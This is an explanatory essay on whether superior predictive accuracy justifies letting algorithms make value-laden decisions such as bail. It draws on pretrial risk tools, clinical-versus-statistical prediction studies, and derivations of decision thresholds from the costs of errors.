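# Does superior predictive accuracy justify handing value-laden decisions to AI?

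## What is the argument from accuracy, and what makes a decision value-laden?

Courts, banks and hospitals make many decisions that depend on forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, a borrower will repay or a patient will get worse. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' informal forecasts with those of statistical rules. A statistical rule is any fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction, from a simple checklist to a machine-learning model. The rules have usually done at least as well as the experts, and some people conclude that such systems should therefore make the decisions too, an inference known here as the argument from accuracy.

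### A bail hearing in Cleveland

In late August 2017, Hercules Shepherd Jr., eighteen, appeared before Judge Jimmy Jackson Jr. in a Cleveland courtroom, two nights after police caught him with a little cocaine at a traffic stop. *AI in the court* (O'Brien and Kang, 2018) reports that the front of his file carried two computer-generated scores: two out of six for the likelihood of another crime and one out of six for the likelihood of skipping court. His public defender instead pointed out that Shepherd had already missed two days of school in jail, that missing two more could get him expelled, and that college basketball coaches were interested in him. Jackson released him on a personal bond, so he did not have to find bail money.

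The hearing raised two questions, which were how likely Shepherd was to miss court or be arrested again, and how likely that would have to be before the state may jail someone whom no court has convicted. The answer to the first question is a prediction, which later events can support or refute. The judge must then decide whether to jail or release Shepherd, and that decision depends on where the line between the two ought to lie, which later events can't show.

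Scores like Shepherd's come from simple arithmetic. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use, produces two scores on a scale of one to six, plus a warning flag for violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the reform initiative that supports the tool, defines each predicted outcome, the recorded event that the tool forecasts. "Failure to appear" is a missed hearing for which the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step. "New criminal arrest" is any arrest during release, including a citation or summons.

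*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists the points used to calculate each score. For failure to appear, a pending charge, any earlier conviction, and a missed hearing more than two years ago each add one point, while missed hearings in the past two years add two or four. Zero points give a score of one, and the maximum of seven points gives a score of six. For new arrests, being 22 or younger adds two points, which is enough for a score of two. An eighteen-year-old with a clean record therefore scores one for failure to appear and two for a new arrest. Shepherd's file shows the same scores. Under this scheme, the difference between them is due entirely to his age, and his schooling and scholarship are not counted.

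A score of one can be read as a probability only after someone counts what happens to the people who get it. Lovins and Magnuson did this for 7,077 people booked into jail in Multnomah County, Oregon, and found that 14.5 percent of the lowest-scoring group missed court, against 43.2 percent of the highest. A system is calibrated when its stated risks match such counts, so that the predicted outcome occurs in about 30 percent of the cases given a 30 percent risk. A system calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, roughly 10 percent of people with the lowest score missed court, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a court adopting the tool cannot know its own rates until it has collected local data.

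Calibration also does not show that a system can distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. A rule that gave every defendant the county's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The usual measure of the ability to distinguish people is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. In Multnomah County, that probability was about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

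Suppose a court jailed everyone in the highest group so that they could not miss a hearing. (Multnomah's judges do not do this; they use the scores to set how closely staff monitor people after release.) About 57 of every 100 people jailed would have come to court anyway. These are false positives, people the court acted against who would have done no harm. If the court released the whole group instead, about 43 of every 100 would miss court. These are false negatives, cases where the court did not act and harm followed. The threshold is the predicted probability above which the court acts. Lowering it produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and with a tool this imprecise, no threshold makes both small.

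The two errors also differ in how visible they are. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can know whether he would have appeared in court if he had been released. When a released defendant disappears, the mistake is visible and can be traced to the judge. McKay notes that this asymmetry may push decision-makers towards harshness.

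### How much a month in jail counts

Choosing a threshold means deciding how bad each error is. Those judgements are the value weights, which are how much each good or bad result, and each person's interest, counts in the decision. A short formula gives the threshold once the weights are set, so the hard part is agreeing on the weights.

The legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, ask the reader to imagine jailing people who each have a 20 percent chance of otherwise committing an assault. On average, five detentions then prevent one assault. They find nothing close to a consensus in law or scholarship on whether that is worth it. To help answer the question, they asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery,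 and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

With those weights, if each detention lasts a month, the court inflicts five harms, each as bad as an aggravated assault, to prevent one assault, so it should release everybody. Someone who thinks a detainee's month should count for a tenth as much would weigh half an assault's worth of harm against a whole assault, and would want all five in jail. Both accept the 20 percent estimate, and a better forecast of the same risk would not resolve their disagreement.

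Actual risks are usually below 20 percent. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 percent chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. At that rate, a court would have to detain forty people for a month to prevent one such offence. They conclude that detention to prevent crime almost never passes a cost-benefit test that counts both detainees and victims.

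People can accept the numbers and still reject that conclusion. Some hold that an arrested person is partly to blame for the risk and has a weaker claim to concern. Stevenson and Mayson think this view conflicts with the presumption of innocence, though they admit the intuition is strong. Others think the state may never lock up a responsible adult for what they might do, whatever the result of the calculation. Mayson (2018), in *Dangerous Defendants*, had already left room for that answer by asking what statistical risk justifies short-term detention, "if any does". Here, a decision is value-laden when its right answer depends on how much weight to give different values, and reasonable people disagree about those weights, as they clearly do about bail.

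### Three steps from accuracy to authority

Set out in full, the argument from accuracy runs:

1. The system predicts better than the person who now decides.
2. Better predictions make better decisions.
3. Whoever decides better should decide.

Grove and Meehl, the best-known advocates of the argument from accuracy, come close to stating it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They reviewed 136 studies and wrote that using the less efficient procedure where people's freedom or careers are at stake is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They move easily from prediction to decision, describing a "more efficient" way of combining data as one "more likely to benefit the person". That is true when a doctor chooses the antibiotic that works best for a sore throat, but much less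 obviously true when an accurate forecast sends a defendant to jail. They are also more modest about who should decide than the argument others have built on such findings. They picture the prediction going to an "empowered third party", such as a judge or a dean, who still has the power to decide.

The claim that the system predicts better is empirical, and Grove and Meehl's rules for admitting studies are a fair description of a good test. The person and the rule must predict the same cases, the rule may not have information that the person lacks, and neither may skip hard cases that the other has to answer. Bail is harder to test because the data show how released defendants behaved, but not how jailed ones would have behaved. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) focuses on this problem, known as selective labels. A comparison with judges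 therefore has to rest partly on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody saw.

Testing whether better predictions make better decisions requires several kinds of evidence. One question is whether the predicted outcome is what people care about. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that developers often train such models on re-arrest, and that police arrest some racial groups more than others even for crimes the groups commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime. Another question is what else the human was trying to achieve. Jackson heard about the looming expulsion, and keeping a teenager in school is a plausible aim for a judge, although no PSA outcome records it. An aim that the decision-maker has but the predicted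 outcome leaves out is an omitted payoff. A direct test is to introduce the system in some courts or cases but not others and compare what happens to people. Even a flawless trial would produce several results, such as fewer people in jail and more missed hearings, and whether that combination is better depends again on the weights.

Evidence of accuracy alone cannot establish that whoever decides better should decide. That claim is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds others, so it needs moral and political argument. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, offer a counterexample: you may be a far better investor than your spendthrift friend and wish them nothing but good, but you still have no right to run their finances. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, grant for the sake of argument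 that AI outperforms human researchers, but observe that a perfect forecast of an election would not replace the election. The claim remains contested, and Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that some philosophers think power is legitimate when no feasible alternative would use it to better effect.

### Four things that can be handed over

"Letting the algorithm decide" covers arrangements that have little in common. It helps to separate four things that people can hand to a system:

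- Advice. The person sees a prediction and does what they like with it. Cleveland's presiding judge, Ronald Adrine, described the scores this way, as one factor among several.
- A default. A recommended action comes attached to the prediction, and it stands unless the person overrides it, that is, departs from it.
- The final decision. The prediction triggers the action and nobody can override it in the individual case.
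- The choice of value weights. The system also determines how much each result counts, and so where the threshold lies.

Adding a recommended default to a prediction can change decisions substantially, even when the prediction stays the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they set no money bail for the low and moderate groups. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among cases near the cut-off. Her explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever wrote it. She calls a recommendation a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. Many different mappings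 fit the same predictions, and in Kentucky the legislature chose which one to recommend.

That matters for the fourth item, the final decision, which can be handed to a machine without handing over all of the other three. A legislature could set the threshold and let a computer apply it without exception. The machine would then make the final decision using weights the legislature had chosen. Courts that use the PSA are supposed to follow a less rigid version of this. APPR tells each jurisdiction to bring together judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and victims' services to decide which release conditions go with which scores, and judges may depart from the result. Many of these groups openly make a policy choice too, adding guidance that a serious violent charge should raise the level of supervision even when the score is low.

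People can also lose control of the weights when an AI only gives advice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) presented language models with pairs of patients who differed in age, past drinking and number of dependents, and asked which of the two should receive a kidney. The models' choices differed systematically from human ones. A doctor who put that question to a chatbot would keep the final say, but the answer would already include a judgment about how much a parent's life counts against a younger person's, and nobody in the hospital would have chosen that judgment.

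### Agreed goals and disputed ones

How much this matters depends on the decision. Almost everyone wants a car's automatic emergency brake to prevent crashes. Even this involves a trade-off, because a brake that responds to shadows can cause a rear-end collision, but people's views on it are similar enough that the argument from accuracy meets little resistance. If the system detects obstacles better than the driver and crashes fall, few would insist on leaving the braking to the driver.

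Deciding who should get a donated liver depends heavily on values. One patient will die soonest without it, another would live longest with it, and a third has waited the longest. With a perfect forecast, doctors would know how long each patient would live with and without the transplant, but they would still have to decide whether urgency, length of survival, or waiting time should matter most.

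Most real decisions lie somewhere between these two. In bail decisions, nearly everyone wants defendants to come to court, the public to be safe and people to stay out of jail, but they disagree about how much of one goal to give up for another. The same prediction can also be used for decisions at different points in this range. If a defendant with a high risk score for missing court gets an extra text message before the hearing, hardly anyone will object to a computer sending it, and APPR reports that court reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent. If the same score leads to a month in jail, the prediction is just as accurate, but the decision now depends on what a month of someone's liberty is worth.

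## Do statistical rules predict better than experts?

The earliest known comparison comes from Illinois prisons in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, including his age, offence and earlier record, and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. He then looked up how often men with each total had broken parole. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, remarks that the statistics nearly always agreed with common sense, for example that married men with steady work and no record were good risks. At Joliet prison the violation rate ran from 1.5 percent in the best group to 76 percent in the worst. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that the best group was 68 men with at least sixteen favourable facts, of whom one offended again, and the worst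 was 25 men with fewer than five, of whom 19 did.

Burgess's 1928 report also compared the tally with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists, who had sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht reports figures for two of the psychiatrists. The first was right 85 percent of the time when he expected a man to succeed and 30 percent of the time when he expected a violation. The second was right 80 and 51 percent of the time. With ten favourable facts as the pass mark, the tally was right 86 and 51 percent of the time. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who revived the question in the 1950s, reported different figures for the tally, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes as 76 and 69 percent. Two different pass marks would explain the gap, since a higher mark raises the success rate among the men who pass and lowers the violation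 rate among those who fail.

On either set of figures, neither psychiatrist beat the tally at both tasks. Grove and Meehl add that the tally rated every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided. But the comparison suffers from selective labels, because it covers only men who had been on parole. Illinois began using the method in 1933 to advise its parole board, which received a statement of each man's odds and still made the decision.

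### Seventy years of comparisons

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered about twenty studies comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical rules. He used "clinical" for any prediction that a person makes informally. By his count, the rule did at least as well as the experts in all but one study, and a later reanalysis found that one to be a tie.

In two early studies that Grove and Meehl describe, statistical rules matched or outperformed experts. In 1943, Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict freshmen's grades using test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. A formula that used only an aptitude test and the high-school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. In 1941, Wittman used a thirty-item scale to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia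 would respond to electroshock. The scale correctly identified 85 percent of those who did not improve, against 49 percent for the psychiatric staff, even though the staff also helped to judge the results. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, so the clinicians had noticed the right things, but the scale combined them better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest review. It analysed in full the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had summarised, which held 617 comparisons, and found the rules about 10 percent more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's tally, the rule clearly won in 64 studies, the expert clearly won in 8, and 64 were roughly tied. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the one between 50 and 60 percent correct. Depending on the method of analysis, the rule won 33 to 47 percent of studies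 and the expert 6 to 16 percent. Recht's summary of the same review gives slightly different shares and a five-point margin for a win.

In most of these studies, the expert had more information than the rule used. The experts' training and experience made little difference. Interviews with patients, which clinicians tend to value highly, made the clinicians' forecasts less accurate relative to the rule's.

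Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners and found that statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians across the 48 comparisons in their most stringent set. Recht reports that the statistical method did better in 52 percent of those comparisons, the clinician did better in 10 percent, and the two tied in 38 percent.

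The main review for hiring and admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured accuracy by the correlation between forecast and outcome, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

| Outcome | Rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
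| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings did much better. A formula tuned to one group usually does worse on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the rule's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed.

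The studies support the claim that statistical rules are seldom less accurate than experts and often somewhat more accurate. "Rules beat experts" is a little too strong, because in the two reviews that counted ties, between about two fifths and half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the rule's favour, since a formula usually costs less than a meeting of professionals. Their point about cost is sensible, but it isn't evidence that rules are more accurate.

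### Why experts lose

Experts often weigh the same kind of information differently from one case to the next. A manager may be impressed by one applicant's test score and barely glance at the next one's. In a 1970 study, Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the results of a long personality questionnaire and asked them to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings, not to the patients' actual diagnoses, so it could only copy the clinician's habits, including the mistaken ones. Each formula still predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied those habits consistently.

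Replacing judges with models of themselves produces only a small gain in such studies, but Grove and Meehl count fifteen replications, and a later meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann also supports the practice. Kuncel and colleagues cite research on whether clinicians who depart from their usual pattern are responding to something real about the patient that a formula missed. The departures were mostly noise and typically contained little or no additional information.

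Experts also choose poor weights, but this matters less than one might expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that a formula can put every input on a common scale, weight them all equally, and still predict better than expert judges. This works because the inputs tend to rise and fall together. Applicants with good grades tend to have good test scores too, so shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes who ranks highest. Kuncel and colleagues note that a formula still predicts well when its weights change, unless one changes sign, as it would if good grades started to predict bad work. Burgess's one-point-per-fact tally worked for the same reason. Fitted weights still help a little. They did best in Grove and Meehl's collection, where plain sums of raw scores did less well.

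A person still has to choose which factors go into the sum, and Dawes's result shows that this choice matters most. In a parole decision, for instance, someone has to know that a job record is relevant and hair colour isn't.

Experience doesn't reliably fix these faults, partly because most professionals get poor feedback. A parole board never learns how the men it kept in prison would have behaved outside, and a psychologist may never hear what became of a patient. People also remember their successes better than their failures. Even good feedback helps less than one would hope. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they were right, but they were still much less accurate than a formula that gave four scores equal weight.

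### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to this. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and you learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with 84 percent. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare facts, and together they might affect a lot of cases. An expert who notices them should be able to beat the formula.

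Grove and Meehl answer that experts' departures from the rule, taken together, must be wrong at least as often as they are right. Suppose an expert and a rule each make 100 yes-or-no forecasts and disagree on 20. They score the same on the other 80. If the expert is right in 12 of the 20, the rule is right in the remaining 8, and the expert finishes four ahead. Experts would therefore come out ahead if their departures were right more often than wrong, but the studies hardly ever find this.

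They add that real cases seldom resemble the example of the leg cast, which anyone can see and which everyone agrees will change a person's plans for the evening. A parole board that senses remorse may be wrong about whether the prisoner feels it and about whether remorse keeps people out of trouble.

The arithmetic covers all departures from the formula together, and Grove and Meehl admit that this leaves a gap. Most departures probably come from inconsistency rather than anything special about the case, but a few good calls could be hidden among many bad ones, and a ban on departures would lose those too. They advise departing from the formula only when the reason is as obvious as a leg in a cast. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested whether experts can follow this advice.

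### Why an average favours the rule

Recht offers a more general explanation. He uses standard decision theory to argue that once people agree to score predictions by an average, the statistical rule does better than experts almost by definition.

1. Record the same items about every person, and pick one outcome to predict. Call the outcome y, with y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it does not.
2. Choose a scoring function S(p, y), which is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome turns out to be y. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average penalty over everybody.
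3. Put people with identical records into the same group. They must all get the same prediction, because the record is all the forecaster has to go on.
4. If the outcome happened to a share q of a group, the group's average penalty is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0). The overall average is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by the group's share of the population.
5. The prediction for one group has no effect on any other group's penalty. The best forecaster therefore picks, for each group, the p that makes the expression in step 4 as small as possible.

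That expression contains only the rate q and the scoring function S. Nobody knows q before the outcomes are in, so the forecaster uses the past rate among similar people and relies on the future being much the same.

In Burgess's worst group, for example, 19 of 25 men offended again, so q is 0.76. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome. The best prediction under this score is 76 percent for every man in the group, which gives an average penalty of about 0.18. Predicting with certainty that every man will offend again gives an average penalty of 0.24.

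Now suppose the forecaster has to say yes or no. If every mistake adds one penalty point, predicting that all 25 will offend gets 6 points and predicting that none will gets 19, so "yes" is the better answer. If a wrong "yes" adds four points, because it might keep a harmless man in prison, "yes" gets 24 points and "no" still gets 19. The best prediction is now "no", even though the past rate hasn't changed. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that whoever chooses the metric has in effect already chosen the best procedure.

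The derivation sets a limit on how well any forecaster can predict from the recorded data, but it doesn't show that an actual rule will get near that limit, because the rule has to estimate q from a finite number of past cases. With 21 yes-or-no facts there are more than two million possible records, and Burgess had about 3,000 parolees. He dealt with this by treating men with the same total as alike, which is a guess. If the guess is bad, or there are too few cases, the rule can predict worse than a sensible expert. The derivation also doesn't cover the broken leg, because it assumes that the expert and the rule have the same information, and an expert who has seen the cast has more. The case for the rule in that situation depends on the studies, most of which did let the expert see more.

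Some critics reject the idea of similar cases. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a group in which 80 percent reoffend does not have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport held that he is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, depending on his own life. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. They argue that he would be mad to think the odds irrelevant just because he will play only once.

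They concede that a harder problem remains because each person belongs to many groups with different rates. Meehl, then 75, could have estimated his own risk of dying within a year from figures for white men of his age, for those who had his heart-valve damage, or for those who also walked five miles a day. Each group's rate is correct, and choosing among them takes judgement.

### Where the result applies

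Meehl never claimed that a formula could replace clinicians in general. His question, as Recht reconstructs it, covers only problems that meet certain conditions.

Statistical rules need a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner reoffends or a student graduates. Meehl thought clinical skill was essential for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient.

The facts must be in a form that a machine can read. In 1954 that meant punched cards and tick-boxes, and a clinician often had to watch the patient and fill them in. Language models can now also process electronic health records, so this condition excludes far less than it used to.

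A comparison between a statistical rule and an expert is fair only if both have the same information. A doctor who knows something that isn't in the patient's file may predict better than the rule, and the best remedy is often to add that information to the file so the rule can use it.

Finally, the world has to stay much as it was when the rule was made. Recht thinks rules fail in practice most often because it doesn't. Technology companies retrain their systems constantly because the predictions become less accurate, while some medical risk scores stay unchanged for decades although they stop working well within years. Grove and Meehl reply that an expert's habits also come from the past. That is fair, but an expert who hears that the parole law has changed can adjust immediately, whereas a formula stays the same until somebody updates it.

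### Better than experts, but how accurate?

A rule can beat the experts and still predict badly. In Kuncel and colleagues' review, the rules' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19 percent of the variation in how well people do their jobs.

In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how far modern methods could overcome such limits. They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables from the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, and the organisers scored the entries on outcomes they had held back. On a scale where 0 is no better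 than predicting the average for everybody and 1 is perfect, the best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. No experts took part, so the contest doesn't show that a social worker would have done better, but it suggests that data and computing power alone may not make people's lives predictable.

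Ordinary people may be able to match a rule that predicts this weakly. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited volunteers online and showed them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving age, sex and criminal history. The volunteers predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years and were right about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

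Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But the original volunteers were told after every answer whether they were right, which doesn't happen to judges. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. Algorithms also did better in the three other datasets the researchers tested, and when both sides had more information. People match an algorithm most easily when they see only a few relevant facts and get immediate feedback, and judges working from real case files have neither of these advantages.

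### Language models against forecasters

All of these rules needed a table of past cases. Language models can attempt questions for which nobody has one, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by June. Karger and colleagues (2025) built *ForecastBench* to test this. It collects forecasts from models and people about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the models' training data. Forecasts are graded with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported an average of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The leading models had by then overtaken members of the public. If they kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected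 them to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

Language models had already outperformed specialists on a narrower task. In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed neuroscientists and models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real finding and one with an altered one, and asked which was real. The models were right 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent. Because the studies were already complete, the answers were easier to score than forecasts about the world, but the models could have memorised the abstracts, so the researchers checked for signs of that.

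Both tests fit Recht's description closely. Each question has a short list of possible answers, and the score is an average over many questions. But there is no equivalent of Burgess's parole table in which to look up the rate q for a treaty between two particular countries. A model, like a human forecaster, has to select which past events are similar enough to count, and the basis for its selection is much harder to check than a list of 21 facts.

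## Where do values enter a decision that rests on a prediction?

Once a court has decided how bad each kind of mistake is, a short formula gives the threshold for jailing a defendant. Values also shape the forecast, because someone has to choose which event to predict, which facts to use, and which groups will bear more of the errors.

### From a probability to a threshold

Suppose a court can either jail a defendant or release him, and p is the probability that he will miss his hearing if released. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive, which is jailing a defendant who would have appeared, and C_FN the harm from a false negative, which is releasing one who then misses his hearing. Any kind of harm can count, such as a lost job or a frightened witness.

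1. If the court jails him, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
2. If the court releases him, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.
3. Jailing him is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN.
4. Rearranged, this means the court should jail him when p is greater than C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side of step 4 is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio between the two costs, so doubling both changes nothing.

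| Cost of a false positive to cost of a false negative | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 4:1 | 0.8 |
| 1:1 | 0.5 |
| 1:4 | 0.2 |

Elkan derives a general version of this formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than annoying a customer would.

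The formula above assigns no harm to correct decisions, but jail also harms people who really would have disappeared. C_FN must therefore be the harm that jail would prevent minus the harm that jail does. According to the median answer in Stevenson and Mayson's survey, a month in jail is as bad as the aggravated assault it might prevent, which makes C_FN zero and the threshold 100 percent. If the harm to the detainee is given a tenth of that weight, the threshold is 10 percent.

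Other published estimates imply very different thresholds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as wrongly labelling someone high-risk, which gives thresholds from about 28 percent down to 6 percent or less. For auditors predicting bankruptcies, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) quotes one estimate that missing a failing company is about 35 times as costly as wrongly flagging a healthy one, and another that it is 10 to 50 times as costly. An auditor who accepted the second estimate would flag a company at a bankruptcy risk somewhere between 2 and 9 percent.

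A decision with more than two options has more than one threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. If it is above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing, and between the two, the test is worth its risks.

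### A better model with the wrong weights

Suppose two calibrated models, one fine-grained and one coarse, assess the same 1,000 defendants. The fine-grained model puts 200 of them at 60 percent risk, 300 at 30 percent and 500 at 5 percent. The coarse model doesn't separate the first two groups, so it puts all 500 of those people at 42 percent and the rest at 5 percent. The fine-grained model is more accurate, with a Brier score of about 0.135 against 0.146.

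If the court thinks both errors equally bad, its threshold should be 0.5. With the fine model, it jails the 200 people in the top group, of whom 80 would have come to court, and releases 115 people who then disappear. With the coarse model, nobody's predicted risk reaches 0.5, so the court releases everyone and 235 disappear. The last line of the table shows what happens if somebody sets the fine model's threshold at 0.2 instead.

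| Model and threshold | Jailed | False positives | False negatives | Total cost if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 115 | 195 |
| Coarse, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 235 | 235 |
| Fine, 0.2 | 500 | 290 | 25 | 315 |

The fine model with the wrong threshold is the worst of the three options by the court's own values. Replacing the coarse model with the fine one prevents 40 errors, but setting the threshold at 0.2 adds 120.

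The weights also determine whether the extra accuracy improves decisions. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, the right threshold is 0.2, but the court then jails the same 500 people under either model, and the weighted total of errors is 390. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the court releases everyone under either model. The fine model leads to better decisions only when the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.6, because the court treats the two groups differently only in that range.

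Accuracy, the most common measure of a model, hides all this. It is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right, and it counts every mistake the same, so choosing the most accurate model and cut-off means accepting a 1:1 ratio between the harms of false positives and false negatives. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms make the same assumption, since they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, with a share above 50 percent. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release, which most legal and ethical traditions reject. In prostate cancer screening,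 it treats unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction as equal in harm to a missed cancer that may kill the patient.

One recommendation is to compare models over the range of thresholds that people seriously defend. The ordinary Brier score in effect averages a model's costs over every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no doctor would use. If doctors' thresholds for ordering a biopsy fall between 5 and 20 percent risk, only a model's performance in that range matters to them. People who disagree about exactly how to weigh missed disease against unnecessary biopsies can then still agree on a model, though the comparison doesn't settle which patients to biopsy.

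### What to predict, and what to leave out

Somebody also has to choose which outcome to predict, and the event people care about is often missing from the records. Coston and colleagues discuss child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They suggest imagining what the agency would ask an oracle that knew the future, such as whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

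No database has the answer, so developers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. One candidate is whether anyone reports the family to the hotline again. But people sometimes call when nothing is wrong, and a child can suffer without anybody calling. People are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour, even when the risk to the child is the same. Another is whether the authorities remove the child from home, but they can do so only after an investigation, which introduces the problem of selective labels.

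The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model of this kind, defended removal as a reasonable proxy. They showed that children with higher scores were also more likely to go to hospital later with an injury. That is good evidence that the scores track physical harm, but the agency must still decide how much to care about neglect that leaves no injury. A model that predicts removal well could still miss many such cases. Hospitals have the same problem when they use health spending as a proxy for illness.

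Even a good proxy may cover only one of several goals. A hotline worker may want to protect children from both immediate danger and years of neglect, and a model trained on only one of these will look better in testing than it performs in use. The same problem arises in court when judges have goals that the model omits.

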